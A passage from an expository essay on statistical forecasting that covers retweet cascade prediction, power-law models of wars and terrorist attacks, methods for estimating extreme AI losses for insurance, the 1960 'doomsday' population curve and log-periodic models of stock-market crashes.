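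### Forecasting before anyone has shared the post

Martin and colleagues use the term "peeking" for forecasting a process from data on its early stages. This method can only predict a post's future popularity from its popularity so far, so it doesn't help someone decide what to write.

They therefore tried to predict how often a tweet would be retweeted from information available before it was posted, using 852 million tweets from February 2015. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that a forecast explains. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always guessing the average.

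The content of the linked page predicted almost nothing, with an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought R² close to 0.2. Adding how often people had previously retweeted that user raised it to 0.42, and to 0.48 for the tweets with the most complete information. Other details added almost nothing, and more than half of the variation remained unexplained.

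Some of that could be due to missing information. To see how much might be chance, Martin and colleagues used an SIR model to simulate 8 billion cascades on an artificial network of 7 million users. When all posts were equally infectious and the forecaster knew everything about the starting conditions, the best possible R² was about 0.93. When the average reproduction number was 0.2 and varied by just 15 per cent between posts, the limit fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact value. This is probably because the more infectious posts sometimes produce very large cascades, and whether a particular one does is largely luck.

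Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the limits depend on the simulated network and on R², which is sensitive to a few very large cascades. But the simulations show that a good model can still make poor forecasts, because an epidemic with a known reproduction number can end in very different ways.

### The shape of a cascade

The SIR model can closely reproduce the sizes of Twitter cascades. Martin and colleagues cite work by Sharad Goel and others in which the model matched both the average and the full range of sizes, with reproduction numbers below 1. This match does not show that popular posts usually travel from friend to friend in long chains, as measles does.

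Goel and colleagues measured the shape of cascades by their structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in the cascade. If everyone shares the post directly from its author, the value is just under 2 however many people take part. If 100 people pass it along in a single chain, the value is about 34. *The Message or the Messenger?* (2017) reports that they found almost no relationship between this measure and popularity, with a correlation of 0.04 for petitions. Large cascades ranged from single broadcasts to long chains.

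On the Chinese network Weibo, most cascades are close to pure broadcasts. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) gives a median structural virality of between 1.97 and 2.26 for posts with up to 3,000 shares. For more popular posts it was 2.05, which the survey attributes to promotion by celebrities and organisations with many followers. A model in which everyone has a similar number of contacts would not capture this pattern. SEISMIC handles it reasonably well because it uses the follower count of each person who shares.

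### Behaviour that needs several contacts

In the SIR model, each contact with an infected person carries the same risk of infection, regardless of how many contacts came before. This assumption fits the spread of a virus and probably of a funny video, but people may want to see several friends do something before they do it themselves, especially if it takes effort.

Damon Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). He placed 1,528 volunteers in artificial online communities and assigned each a set of "health buddies". In some communities a person's buddies were mostly connected to each other, and in others the connections were random. Everyone within a matched pair of communities had the same number of buddies. Participants received an email when a buddy registered for a health forum.

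A disease would spread faster through the random network, because in a tightly knit group many contacts are with people who have already been exposed. Registration for the health forum instead spread faster through the clustered communities, where about 54 per cent of people registered, compared with 38 per cent in the random ones. People who received more than one notice were more likely to register. Because Centola assigned the connections at random, similarity between friends cannot explain the result. Some people joined after a single notice, so repeated exposure helped but was not necessary.

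The difference matters for forecasts because an SIR model fitted to the slow early phase could badly underestimate later growth. Suppose everyone has ten randomly chosen contacts and 1 per cent of people have adopted a behaviour. About 9.6 per cent of people then have at least one contact who has adopted it, but only 0.4 per cent have two or more. When 10 per cent have adopted it, the figures are 65 per cent and 26 per cent. The share of people with at least one such contact has grown about sevenfold, and the share with two or more about sixtyfold.

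In simulations of behaviour that spreads through repeated exposure, *Emergence of Phase Transitions in Complex Contagions* (2026) finds that most cascades die out quickly, while a minority reach much of the network. The average size is therefore a poor forecast, because few cascades end up near it. Cascades that started with well-connected people were much more likely to grow large, although some of these also died out.

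Evidence from real networks is less clear. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) compared several kinds of large Facebook cascade and found that those requiring more effort tended to spread more slowly than simple resharing. They could still become large, partly because people nominated particular friends, and a personal request is hard to ignore. So slow spread alone does not prove that people needed several exposures.

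### Newer models and stricter tests

Most recent methods use neural networks instead of an aftershock equation. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Multi-View Information Cascade Popularity Prediction*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a post's text, images, author details and early shares. They watched each tweet for an hour and predicted its growth over three days. Their average squared error, on a logarithmic scale, was 1.24, compared with 1.26 for the best existing method.

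DeepHawkes, a neural network modelled on the Hawkes process, scored 1.64. A basic neural network did better, at 1.45, using only summary statistics such as the number and speed of early shares, so an aftershock-like structure was evidently no great advantage. If the score uses base-2 logarithms, as the training did, 1.24 means that forecasts of further growth were typically wrong by a factor of about two. This can't be compared with SEISMIC's 15 per cent error, which is based on totals that include the retweets already seen and comes from much more popular tweets.

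Common testing methods can also make these models look more accurate than they are. Many studies split cascades at random into training and test sets, so a model may learn from events that happened after the ones it has to predict. In *From Leakage to Fidelity*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared random splits with chronological ones, in which the training data always come before the test data. For citations of physics papers, the errors of seven models were 38 to 151 per cent higher with the chronological split, and a different model performed best.

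Posts on social media showed no such pattern. On Twitter, six of the seven models had slightly lower errors in the chronological test. The two tests used different observation periods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on later data. Zhao and colleagues and Martin and colleagues both trained their models on earlier tweets and tested them on later ones, so their results are free of that effect.

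Peng and colleagues' data also show that the set of active Twitter users changed quickly. Of all the people active in either of two consecutive two-day periods, only about 16 per cent were active in both. The Twitter data are from 2012 and the Weibo data are from a single day in 2016, so they are weak evidence about how posts spread in 2026.

### Why the short forecasts did better

SEISMIC's basic formula has the same kind of error as the Facebook model, because it is based on the assumption that current rates will continue. Zhao and colleagues had tens of thousands of tweets with known final totals, so they could measure the error and calculate a correction factor, which falls from 0.80 ten minutes after a tweet to 0.33 after six hours. Cannarella and Spechler could not have worked out a similar correction from their one completed case, MySpace, and testing their model on new networks would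 have taken years.

The short horizon also made the problem easier. On average, the tweets in SEISMIC's dataset received 75 per cent of their retweets within six hours, so much of the final total was often known when the forecast was made. Twitter itself changed little in two weeks, so SEISMIC could omit a term for people leaving the site. Cannarella and Spechler had to predict a fall of about 60 percentage points that had not begun, over years in which phones, competitors and Facebook itself could change.

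Zhao and colleagues measured retweets directly, whereas Cannarella and Spechler used searches as a proxy for Facebook use. But Zhao and colleagues also suggested that Twitter could rank content using predictions like those from SEISMIC. Posts with high predicted retweet counts would then gain retweets because of the forecast, creating a feedback loop like the one in predictive policing.

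## Wars, terrorist attacks and AI losses sized like earthquakes

The models in the earlier cases forecast when events will happen or how many there will be. Seismologists also have a rule for how large they will be. In the 1940s Beno Gutenberg and Charles Richter found that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. A region with 100 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above can expect about ten of magnitude 5 or above, and one of magnitude 6 or above. The Gutenberg-Richter law puts this as

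log₁₀ N = a − bM

Here N is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude M, a depends on how active the region is, and b is close to 1 in most places. Seismologists can fit the line to the many small earthquakes and extend it to estimate how often to expect one larger than any on record. Other researchers have tried the same with wars, terrorist attacks and, recently, losses caused by AI.

### Power laws

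Magnitude is a logarithmic scale, and one step up means about 32 times as much energy. Earthquakes that release 32 times as much energy are therefore a tenth as common, whatever size one starts from. A distribution with this property is a power law. The probability of an event of size x is proportional to x^(−α) above some minimum size, and the share of those events that reach at least size x is

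(x / minimum)^(−(α − 1))

The exponent α determines how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. For earthquake energy, α is about 1.67, so events ten times larger are 4.6 times rarer. With an exponent of 2.4, they are 25 times rarer.

Power laws have heavy tails, unlike the distributions of most everyday quantities. Clauset (2019) calculates in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* that if American heights followed a power law with the same average as now, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall. When the exponent α is 2 or less, the theoretical mean is infinite, so the average of recorded events never settles, because occasionally a new event is large enough to pull it up.

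Lewis Fry Richardson, a meteorologist who pioneered the calculation of weather forecasts from physical equations, found this pattern in wars. From the wars of 1820 to 1945, he concluded that death tolls follow a power law and that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate. According to *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, the pattern implies that there is no fundamental statistical difference between rare, catastrophic wars and common, smaller ones. Estimating the chance of a huge event from small ones relies on that assumption.

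### The chance of another 9/11

*Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2012) examines whether the attacks of 11 September 2001 were a statistical fluke. It uses a database of 13,274 deadly attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The attacks in New York killed 2,749 people, and the next largest, a set of truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500. Roughly 1,100 attacks killed ten or more people, and their death tolls fitted a power law with an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1.

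With this exponent, the formula above gives the share of severe attacks that kill at least 2,749 people as (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about one in 2,600. Among 1,100 severe attacks, the expected number that large is 0.42, and the chance of at least one is 35 per cent.

| Exponent | Severe attacks that reach 2,749 deaths | Chance of at least one in 1,100 | Chance of at least one ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
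| 2.3 | 1 in 1,480 | 52% | 3.7% |
| 2.4 | 1 in 2,600 | 35% | 1.7% |
| 2.5 | 1 in 4,560 | 21% | 0.8% |

The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack varies by a factor of two and a half within the exponent's margin of error, and the estimate for an attack ten times larger varies by a factor of nearly five. A small error in the exponent matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the data.

Clauset and Woodard did this calculation more carefully. They removed 9/11 from the data, so that it could not raise its own estimated probability, and drew 10,000 random samples from the remaining attacks. They fitted a power law to each sample, calculated the chance of an attack as large as 9/11, and averaged the results. The average was 30 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 20 to 40. When they also estimated where the tail begins, the average rose to 35 per cent and the range widened to 18 to 67.

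Two other heavy-tailed curves in the study fitted the data about as well but fall off faster at extreme sizes. The stretched exponential gave a chance of 19 per cent, and the log-normal gave 11 per cent. The study's best-known result, a chance of 11 to 35 per cent over the 40 years, therefore mostly reflects the choice of curve, and 1,100 severe attacks were not enough to settle which curve is right.

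All of these estimates support the conclusion that 9/11 was not a freak event, but the probability of an attack that large is less certain than the published range suggests. It rose to 56 per cent when Clauset and Woodard fitted separate curves for different types of weapon, and was 48 per cent for international attacks alone.

Their forecast for 2012 to 2021 depended even more on how many attacks there would be. If deadly attacks continued at about 2,000 a year, the chance of another 9/11 was 19 to 46 per cent. At 400 a year it was 4 to 12 per cent, and at 10,000 a year it was 64 to 94 per cent. It was hard to tell from the database which rate to expect, because the annual number had risen from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

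No attack of that size happened in those ten years. This barely tests the middle forecast of a 46 per cent chance, which left a 54 per cent chance of no such attack. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2013) points out that people also misread such numbers. The same risk sounds ominous as an 11 to 35 per cent chance over 40 years but negligible as roughly 1 in 100,000 per day.

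### Is the peace since 1945 a matter of luck?

Clauset's 2019 study of war, which builds on his 2018 paper, covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, including nearly 60 years that Richardson never saw. The 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths fit a power law with an exponent of 1.53 ± 0.07. Smaller wars do not quite follow it. The gaps between wars fit a constant rate of about one new war every two years.

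If the pattern of wars has not changed since 1823, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War (16.6 million battle deaths) is 43 per cent per century. This figure is sensitive to the exponent. The simple formula gives 55 per cent with an exponent of 1.46, 37 per cent with 1.53 and 23 per cent with 1.60.

Many historians and political scientists think the pattern of wars did change. Clauset counted a war as large if it was in the deadliest quarter of wars, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. From 1823 to 1939, a large war began every 6.2 years on average. From 1940 to 2003, only five began, or one every 12.8 years.

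Clauset simulated alternative histories to see whether chance could explain the difference. He kept the actual starting date of each war but drew its death toll at random from the historical tolls. In 62 per cent of the simulations, a period occurred that was at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. He concluded that a long peace like this is entirely typical of a world in which the risk of war never changes.

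The 62 per cent figure makes the peace look more ordinary than it was, because it is the chance of a quiet period anywhere in the 181 years. That is the right test for someone who searched the record for its quietest stretch, but scholars had reasons to expect a change after the Second World War in particular, such as nuclear weapons and new alliances. By a rough calculation for the years from 1940 alone, the chance of five or fewer large wars is about 15 per cent at the average rate for the whole record and about 6 per cent at the rate before 1940. Neither result is significant by the usual standard, but both are much weaker support than the 62 per cent figure for the view that nothing changed.

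Clauset also calculated how long the postwar peace would have to last to be convincing. If large wars continued at the postwar rate of one every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003 before 95 per cent of simulated histories had more large wars than the real one. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less, but Russia's war in Ukraine has since passed the threshold for a large war several times over.

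Clauset acknowledges that his test can rule out only a dramatic change. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) used methods designed to detect shifts in heavy-tailed data, and found them around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, as well as in the 1830s and 1994. These shifts are evidence that the process has not stayed constant since 1823, but they do not show that the latest change will last.

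### What Pinker and his critics disagree about

The psychologist Steven Pinker popularised the idea that violence has declined in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare events and risk, replied in an essay that the long peace is a statistical illusion. ProSocial World's *Steven Pinker and His Critics* (2012) records the exchange that followed.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker answered that the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast. By "long peace" he meant the near-absence since 1945 of wars between great powers and between developed countries. Clauset's data cover wars between any two states, so his result does not refute Pinker's narrower claim. Clauset suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset the peace in Europe.

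Pinker also argued that luck was an unlikely explanation because countries had cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, and wars of conquest had almost vanished. The last point has looked weaker since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. But evidence of this kind can show a change long before there have been enough wars to show it.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) make a more formal case against a decline. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. Records of ancient wars are poor. Historians put the toll of the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China at 13 million, for example, but the true figure could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb therefore repeated the analysis with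 different death tolls and with some conflicts removed. They report that their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing.

The forum post *No peace in our time?* replied that their own figures fit poorly with the period since 1945. Adjusted for population, the figures imply a war that kills the equivalent of 10 million people today about every 37 years, but there had arguably been none for 70 years. If such wars occur at random, there is a 15 per cent chance of a gap that long. As with Clauset's wars, the peace is somewhat surprising if the risk is constant, but it could still be luck.

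Much of the dispute concerns whether to divide deaths by population. Pinker did so because he was interested in a person's risk of dying violently. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes a war in Yemen should grow when Canada's population does. Because the world's population has grown so much, the division almost always produces a decline. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no noticeable fall in the severity of wars in raw deaths, but some evidence of one after adjusting for population.

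In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that we should measure how warlike states are by how often they use force when they have the opportunity. On that measure he found no general decline over two centuries, although the rate fell after the Cold War. Pinker and Braumoeller could both be right, because a person's risk of dying in a war can fall while states remain as ready to fight as before.

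Pinker argued that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. An average over the whole record would hide both changes.

### Where the tail ends

The energy of an earthquake depends on the area of fault that slips and how far it moves. That area is limited because faults have limited length and rock below a certain depth flows instead of breaking. The largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, and seismologists know of no fault long enough to produce a magnitude of 10. They can bend the Gutenberg-Richter line downwards at the largest magnitudes because they have measured the faults.

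The number of people alive is the only firm limit on the size of a war. Taken literally, Clauset's curve predicts a war with more than 8 billion battle deaths about once every 5,700 years. The curve must therefore bend somewhere, but no war has been large enough to show where.

The expected number of deaths depends heavily on where the cut-off falls. With an exponent of 1.53 and a cut-off at the toll of the Second World War, the average war above Clauset's minimum kills about 300,000 people in battle. With a cut-off at 8 billion deaths, the average is 5.6 million. Both versions fit past wars almost equally well.

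Cirillo and Taleb dealt with the limit by stretching the scale. They converted each death toll Y into a new number,

Z = −H ln(1 − Y/H)

where H is the world's population, 7.2 billion at the time. (This leaves out a small adjustment for the minimum size.) A war that killed 72 million people barely changes, while one that killed 99 per cent of humanity becomes 33 billion. The new scale has no upper limit, so they could fit an ordinary heavy tail to it and then convert back. The average they obtained was finite but at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded wars. They concluded that the record understates the risk because the worst events are too rare to have appeared in it.

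This solves the mathematical problem of an infinite average, but it doesn't identify what would stop a war before it killed everyone. That depends on weapons, institutions and population, all of which have changed. Nuclear weapons made it possible to kill tens of millions of people in a day, a risk that doesn't appear in data from wars before 1945. Alliances and international trade may make a large war less likely, but Clauset notes that both can break down. In his summary of the debate in *Forecasting* (2020), Pasquale Cirillo recommends this kind of model for cautious planning and warns against naive extrapolation.

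### Adding up AI losses

Models of extreme losses from AI start with far less evidence. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, begin with the compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance. Harmful events occur at random at a constant rate, each causes a loss Z drawn from the same distribution, and the total after time t is

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of events so far. With two events a year and an average loss of $5 million, the expected total is $10 million a year.

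The expected total is almost no guide to the risk of a disaster. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the simplest choice, the chance that a given loss exceeds $100 million is about one in 500 million. If they follow a power law with the same average and the exponent found for terrorism, the chance is about one in 380. The chance of at least one such loss over ten years is 5 per cent under the power law, compared with practically zero under the exponential distribution.

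Carpenter and colleagues argue that nobody can specify the distribution of Z for advanced AI, because that requires a list of what could go wrong. Drug regulators already know what liver damage looks like and only have to find out how often a new drug causes it, but nobody has thought of some of the disasters AI could cause. Better statistics cannot fix this, because a curve fitted to past incidents covers only the kinds of harm that have already happened.

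Carpenter and colleagues propose using expert judgment to make up for missing data. One group would write detailed scenarios, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. One of its scenarios specifies the street corner and wind speed for a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues show mathematically that repeating the exercise can produce better estimates than past events alone. Their proof rests on assumptions about what scenarios cost to produce and assess, and it does not show whether real underwriters can put a sensible probability on a disaster that has never happened.

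### Borrowed tails and thresholds

Another approach is to borrow the distribution from a comparable industry. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a warehouse where AI-controlled robots replace ordinary ones. Records of the ordinary robots show how long picking usually takes. The model uses that distribution most of the time, but with a small probability ε it draws from a heavy-tailed distribution to represent rare AI failures. A shape parameter ξ sets how heavy that tail is.

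Data from the older robots support the everyday part of this model, but experts choose ε and ξ, which determine the risk of a disaster. Raising ξ from 0.5 to 1 makes a failure 100 times the typical scale about 26 times as likely, yet months of normal operation might not show which value is closer to the truth. Perrier proposes updating the parameters as AI data arrive, which should work well for common delays but very slowly for extreme ones.

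Perrier (2025) also tries to derive the heavy tail from a mechanism. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes an AI system that stays safe until some parameter, such as computing power or the intensity of attacks on the system, crosses a critical value. The system then jumps to a harmful state. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then essentially the chance of crossing the threshold, so monitoring the parameter would limit the risk of catastrophe.

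That argument works only if losses become enormous as soon as the parameter passes the threshold. But in the paper's worked example, the harmful state starts small and grows with the square root of the distance beyond the threshold. A large loss then occurs only if the parameter goes far past the threshold, and whether the loss distribution has a heavy tail depends on how the parameter varies. The model assumes a form for that variation and uses no data. It shows how a threshold could produce extreme losses, but gives no reason to think that AI systems have such a threshold or that anyone could locate it.

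### Building an estimate step by step

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most developed method, which estimates each part of a scenario and multiplies the estimates instead of fitting a tail. For cybercrime, the parts are the number of criminal groups, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. If ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5 per cent succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 30 per group and the success rate to 8 per cent, the expected damage rises to $48 million a year.

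Murray and colleagues use historical data to help estimate what the figures would be without AI. To estimate the effect of AI, they rely on experts, because they consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if its AI model could solve test problems up to a given difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, discusses the answers with the others, and revises them. A computer then draws thousands of combinations from these ranges to produce a distribution of total damage.

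As a check, the researchers secretly altered three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and he objected to all three. This suggests that he read carefully and found the original figures plausible, though it does not show that they were right.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed the weaknesses of AI risk models, including that most treat their parameters as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts think there is a 50 per cent chance that a new AI system can carry out each one. If the steps are independent, the chance that it can carry out all five is about 3 per cent. If any system that can carry out one step can carry out the rest, the chance is 50 per cent. AI abilities tend to improve together, so the true chance is probably well above 3 per cent.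 But a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate all those relationships.

The workshop also noted that most models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. The models cover only the scenarios that someone chose to include, so their totals may be lower bounds. This makes them better suited to comparing safeguards than to declaring a system safe. Two models can give different estimates of the damage in dollars but the same result for which safeguard would prevent the most.

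The most serious gap is that the catastrophes these AI risk models describe have not happened, so the models cannot be checked against outcomes as a flood model can be checked against records of floods. Researchers can test whether small changes in the inputs overturn a result, but a result that passes may still be wrong. Some, including Murray and colleagues, also use AI models as simulated experts, which Jackson and colleagues warn is circular when the subject is the danger of AI itself.

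### Could anyone fit a tail to AI losses?

A few dozen events can be enough to fit a tail. The error in the exponent α is roughly (α − 1) / √n, where n is the number of events above the minimum size. For Clauset's 51 wars, that gives 0.07, which matches his published figure. With 50 comparable AI losses and a true exponent of 2.4, the error would be about 0.2, and the estimated share of losses at least 100 times the minimum would lie between about 1 in 250 and 1 in 1,600. An insurer might find that range useful, though 50 losses would be too few to establish whether a power law was the right curve.

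Making the losses comparable is harder. Clauset could count battle deaths in every war, but AI incidents range from bad legal advice to stolen data, and many have no agreed cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models insurance for AI agents, reports that no systematic claims history exists. It sets loss sizes by scenario and uses records of cyber losses only to check that the amounts are reasonable in scale. Those records are the closest available substitute for data on the largest AI losses, but they mostly describe attacks by people and failures of conventional software.

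Insurers also doubt that the tail is stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the worst incidents are becoming more severe, and contrasts invented refund policies in 2022 with lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The lead author works for a company that insures AI, and some co-authors work for insurers and brokers such as QBE and Aon, so many of them would profit from a larger market for AI insurance.

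Their examples may reflect greater exposure as much as a heavier tail, because the largest of many events is usually larger than the largest of a few. If AI losses followed the exponent found for terrorism, ten times as many incidents would make the worst one about five times larger, even if AI had not become more dangerous per incident. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often incidents occur relative to how much people use AI, and how much each incident costs.

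Many companies rely on the same AI models. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80 per cent of business deployments. If one provider's model fails, all the companies that use it may suffer losses at once, but the compound Poisson model assumes that losses are independent. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) concludes that a premium high enough to cover such a failure would be more than any plausible customer would pay. A thousand claims from one failure would also provide only one event for estimating how often such failures happen. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds no historical losses for estimating how strongly AI claims would be correlated in a catastrophe, and suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as stand-ins.

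## Growth curves with a predicted end date: population, markets and AI progress

The curve for a quantity that grows faster as it gets larger can reach infinity on a particular date. In 1960 three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted such a curve to the world's population, and it reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. The physicist Didier Sornette later used related mathematics to forecast stock-market crashes, and in 2025 a widely read forecast of AI progress included a curve that also reaches infinity on a particular date.

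### Reaching infinity in finite time

In exponential growth the percentage growth rate stays constant. A population growing at 2 per cent a year doubles about every 35 years, whatever its size, and is never infinite. Suppose instead that the growth rate is proportional to the size, so that a population twice as large grows at twice the percentage rate. Then dN/dt = kN², and the solution takes three lines:

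d(1/N)/dt = −(1/N²) × dN/dt = −k

1/N = 1/N₀ − kt

N = N₀ / (1 − kN₀t)

The denominator of the last fraction reaches zero at t = 1/(kN₀), when N becomes infinite. If the population starts growing at 2 per cent a year, that happens after 50 years. The population doubles in the first 25 years, again in the next 12.5 and again in the next 6.25, because each doubling takes half the time that is left. After 40 years it is five times its original size, compared with 2.2 times for exponential growth starting at the same rate.

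Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, show that a population N reaches infinity in finite time if it grows in proportion to N^(1+δ) for any δ above zero, not just in proportion to its square (δ = 1). If δ is zero, growth is exponential and there is no end date.

### Doomsday in 2026

Most biological populations grow more slowly as they get crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until they compete for food, and then their number levels off. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) suggested that human populations might instead grow faster as they get larger. People can communicate, so a larger population can form what the paper calls coalitions and protect itself better against nature.

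To test the idea, they collected 24 estimates of world population going back to the time of Christ and fitted this formula:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 is so close to 1 that the curve is almost exactly the solution of dN/dt = kN². The population estimates differed from the curve by about 7 per cent on average, and the end date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The .87 in the end date corresponds to mid-November, but the exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

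The table compares the formula with the World Bank's figures, from FRED's *Population, Total for World*.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8% |
| 1980 | 3.97 | 4.44 | −11% |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.30 | −5% |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.16 | +12% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.00 | +56% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.85 | +238% |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.22 | +1,070% |

For 30 years the forecast was about as accurate as the original fit, which is a good record for a formula with three parameters. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993, but other accounts put the change much earlier. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) dates the growing divergence to the late 1970s, and *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates it to within a few years of the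 1960 paper.

The dates differ because the total population responds slowly to changes in the growth rate. The formula requires that rate to rise every year, but the actual rate peaked at just over 2 per cent in 1963 and fell below 1 per cent by 2020, according to Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*. The formula's growth rate started too low, so the population grew faster than the curve from 1962 to about 1974. After that it grew more slowly, and the two errors cancelled out in the early 1990s. The close match around 1993, three decades after the growth rate had stopped rising, was therefore partly luck.

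### Why the curve failed

By 2020 the formula required the population to grow by 14 per cent a year. Even if nobody died, more than half of all women of childbearing age would have had to give birth that year. Anyone could have worked out in 1960 that the curve was certain to fail before 2026.

The proposed mechanism was partly real. Population grew alongside improvements in farming and medicine, which lowered death rates. But a death rate cannot fall below zero, and a larger population gives nobody a reason to have more children. Birth rates fell in most of the world instead. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

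That is true of the formula, but von Foerster and colleagues ended their paper by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a way for society to keep its population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children. They expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that they never believed in the predicted date and wanted to show that some control of this kind would have to develop.

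The constant k also changed in the past. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, plotted 1/N instead of N. According to the second line of the derivation, this should give a straight line that reaches zero on the end date. From 1700 to 2000 the line is nearly straight and, if extended, reaches zero in 2030. Before 1700 it is about a quarter as steep. Yakovenko attributes the change to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, which would mean that von Foerster and colleagues fitted one curve to two different periods.

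Yakovenko then replaced the infinity with a peak by changing the formula so that 1/N turns back up before it reaches zero. The new curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. This already looks wrong, because the population probably passed the predicted maximum before the end of 2025. The World Bank's figure for the middle of that year was 8.215 billion, with an increase of about 75 million a year. The predicted decline has little support in the data, because the formula makes the fall after 2030 mirror the rise before it.

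Other fits to the same history give other dates. Johansen and Sornette got 2078 from a simple power law and 2052, give or take ten years, from a more elaborate one. They found that many different curves matched the data almost equally well. They interpreted the date as the time of an abrupt change to a new kind of growth, and suggested that the change might already have begun. This interpretation is more sensible than an infinite population but much harder to refute.

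### Stock markets as breaking materials

Johansen and Sornette fitted the same mathematics to share prices, where the supposed change of regime is often a crash. The model comes from the study of how materials rupture. Under a heavy load, a solid develops microscopic cracks that grow and join up, and the cracking accelerates until the solid breaks. Each crack makes a sound, and the total noise predicts when the material will fail better than a detailed study of individual cracks does.

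Traders take the place of cracks. They imitate each other, and rising prices attract more buyers, which raises prices further. Johansen, Sornette and Ledoit (1999), in *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance*, propose that a crash follows a slow build-up of such links between traders, until many of them sell at once. The log-periodic power law describes the price P before the crash:

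ln P = A + B|t − t_c|^α + C|t − t_c|^α cos(ω ln|t − t_c| + φ)

The most important of the seven parameters is t_c, the critical time, when the bubble is most likely to end. A is the logarithm of the price at that time. B and α set the accelerating rise, and C, ω and φ set the size, frequency and timing of the oscillations around it.

Because α lies between 0 and 1, this formula gives a finite price at the end date, unlike the population formula, which gives an infinite value. Only the growth rate becomes infinite. Suppose the final price is 100, B is −0.1, α is 0.5, C is zero and time is in months. The price is 71 a year before the end, 82 four months before and 90 one month before. It rises by about 2 per cent a month over the first eight months and by more than 10 per cent in the last month.

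The oscillations speed up too. With ω at 9.06, each wave is half as long as the one before, so if there is a peak 16 months before the end, the next ones come at 8, 4, 2 and 1 months. *Identifying and Quantifying Financial Bubbles with the Hyped Log-Periodic Power Law Model* (2025) interprets the oscillations as alternating phases of optimism and scepticism among investors. If the pattern is real, the shrinking gaps between peaks reveal t_c well in advance. But share prices fluctuate all the time, and a formula with seven adjustable parameters can fit waves to many series that have none.

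### The sealed forecasts

Sornette's group at ETH Zurich recognised that fits to past crashes would not convince anyone, so in *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) they wrote their forecasts down in advance. They kept the forecasts secret, which kept traders from reacting to them, and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a string of characters that would change if anyone altered a single letter. Six months later they released the documents, and readers could check them against the fingerprints. The group promised to reveal failures as well as successes.

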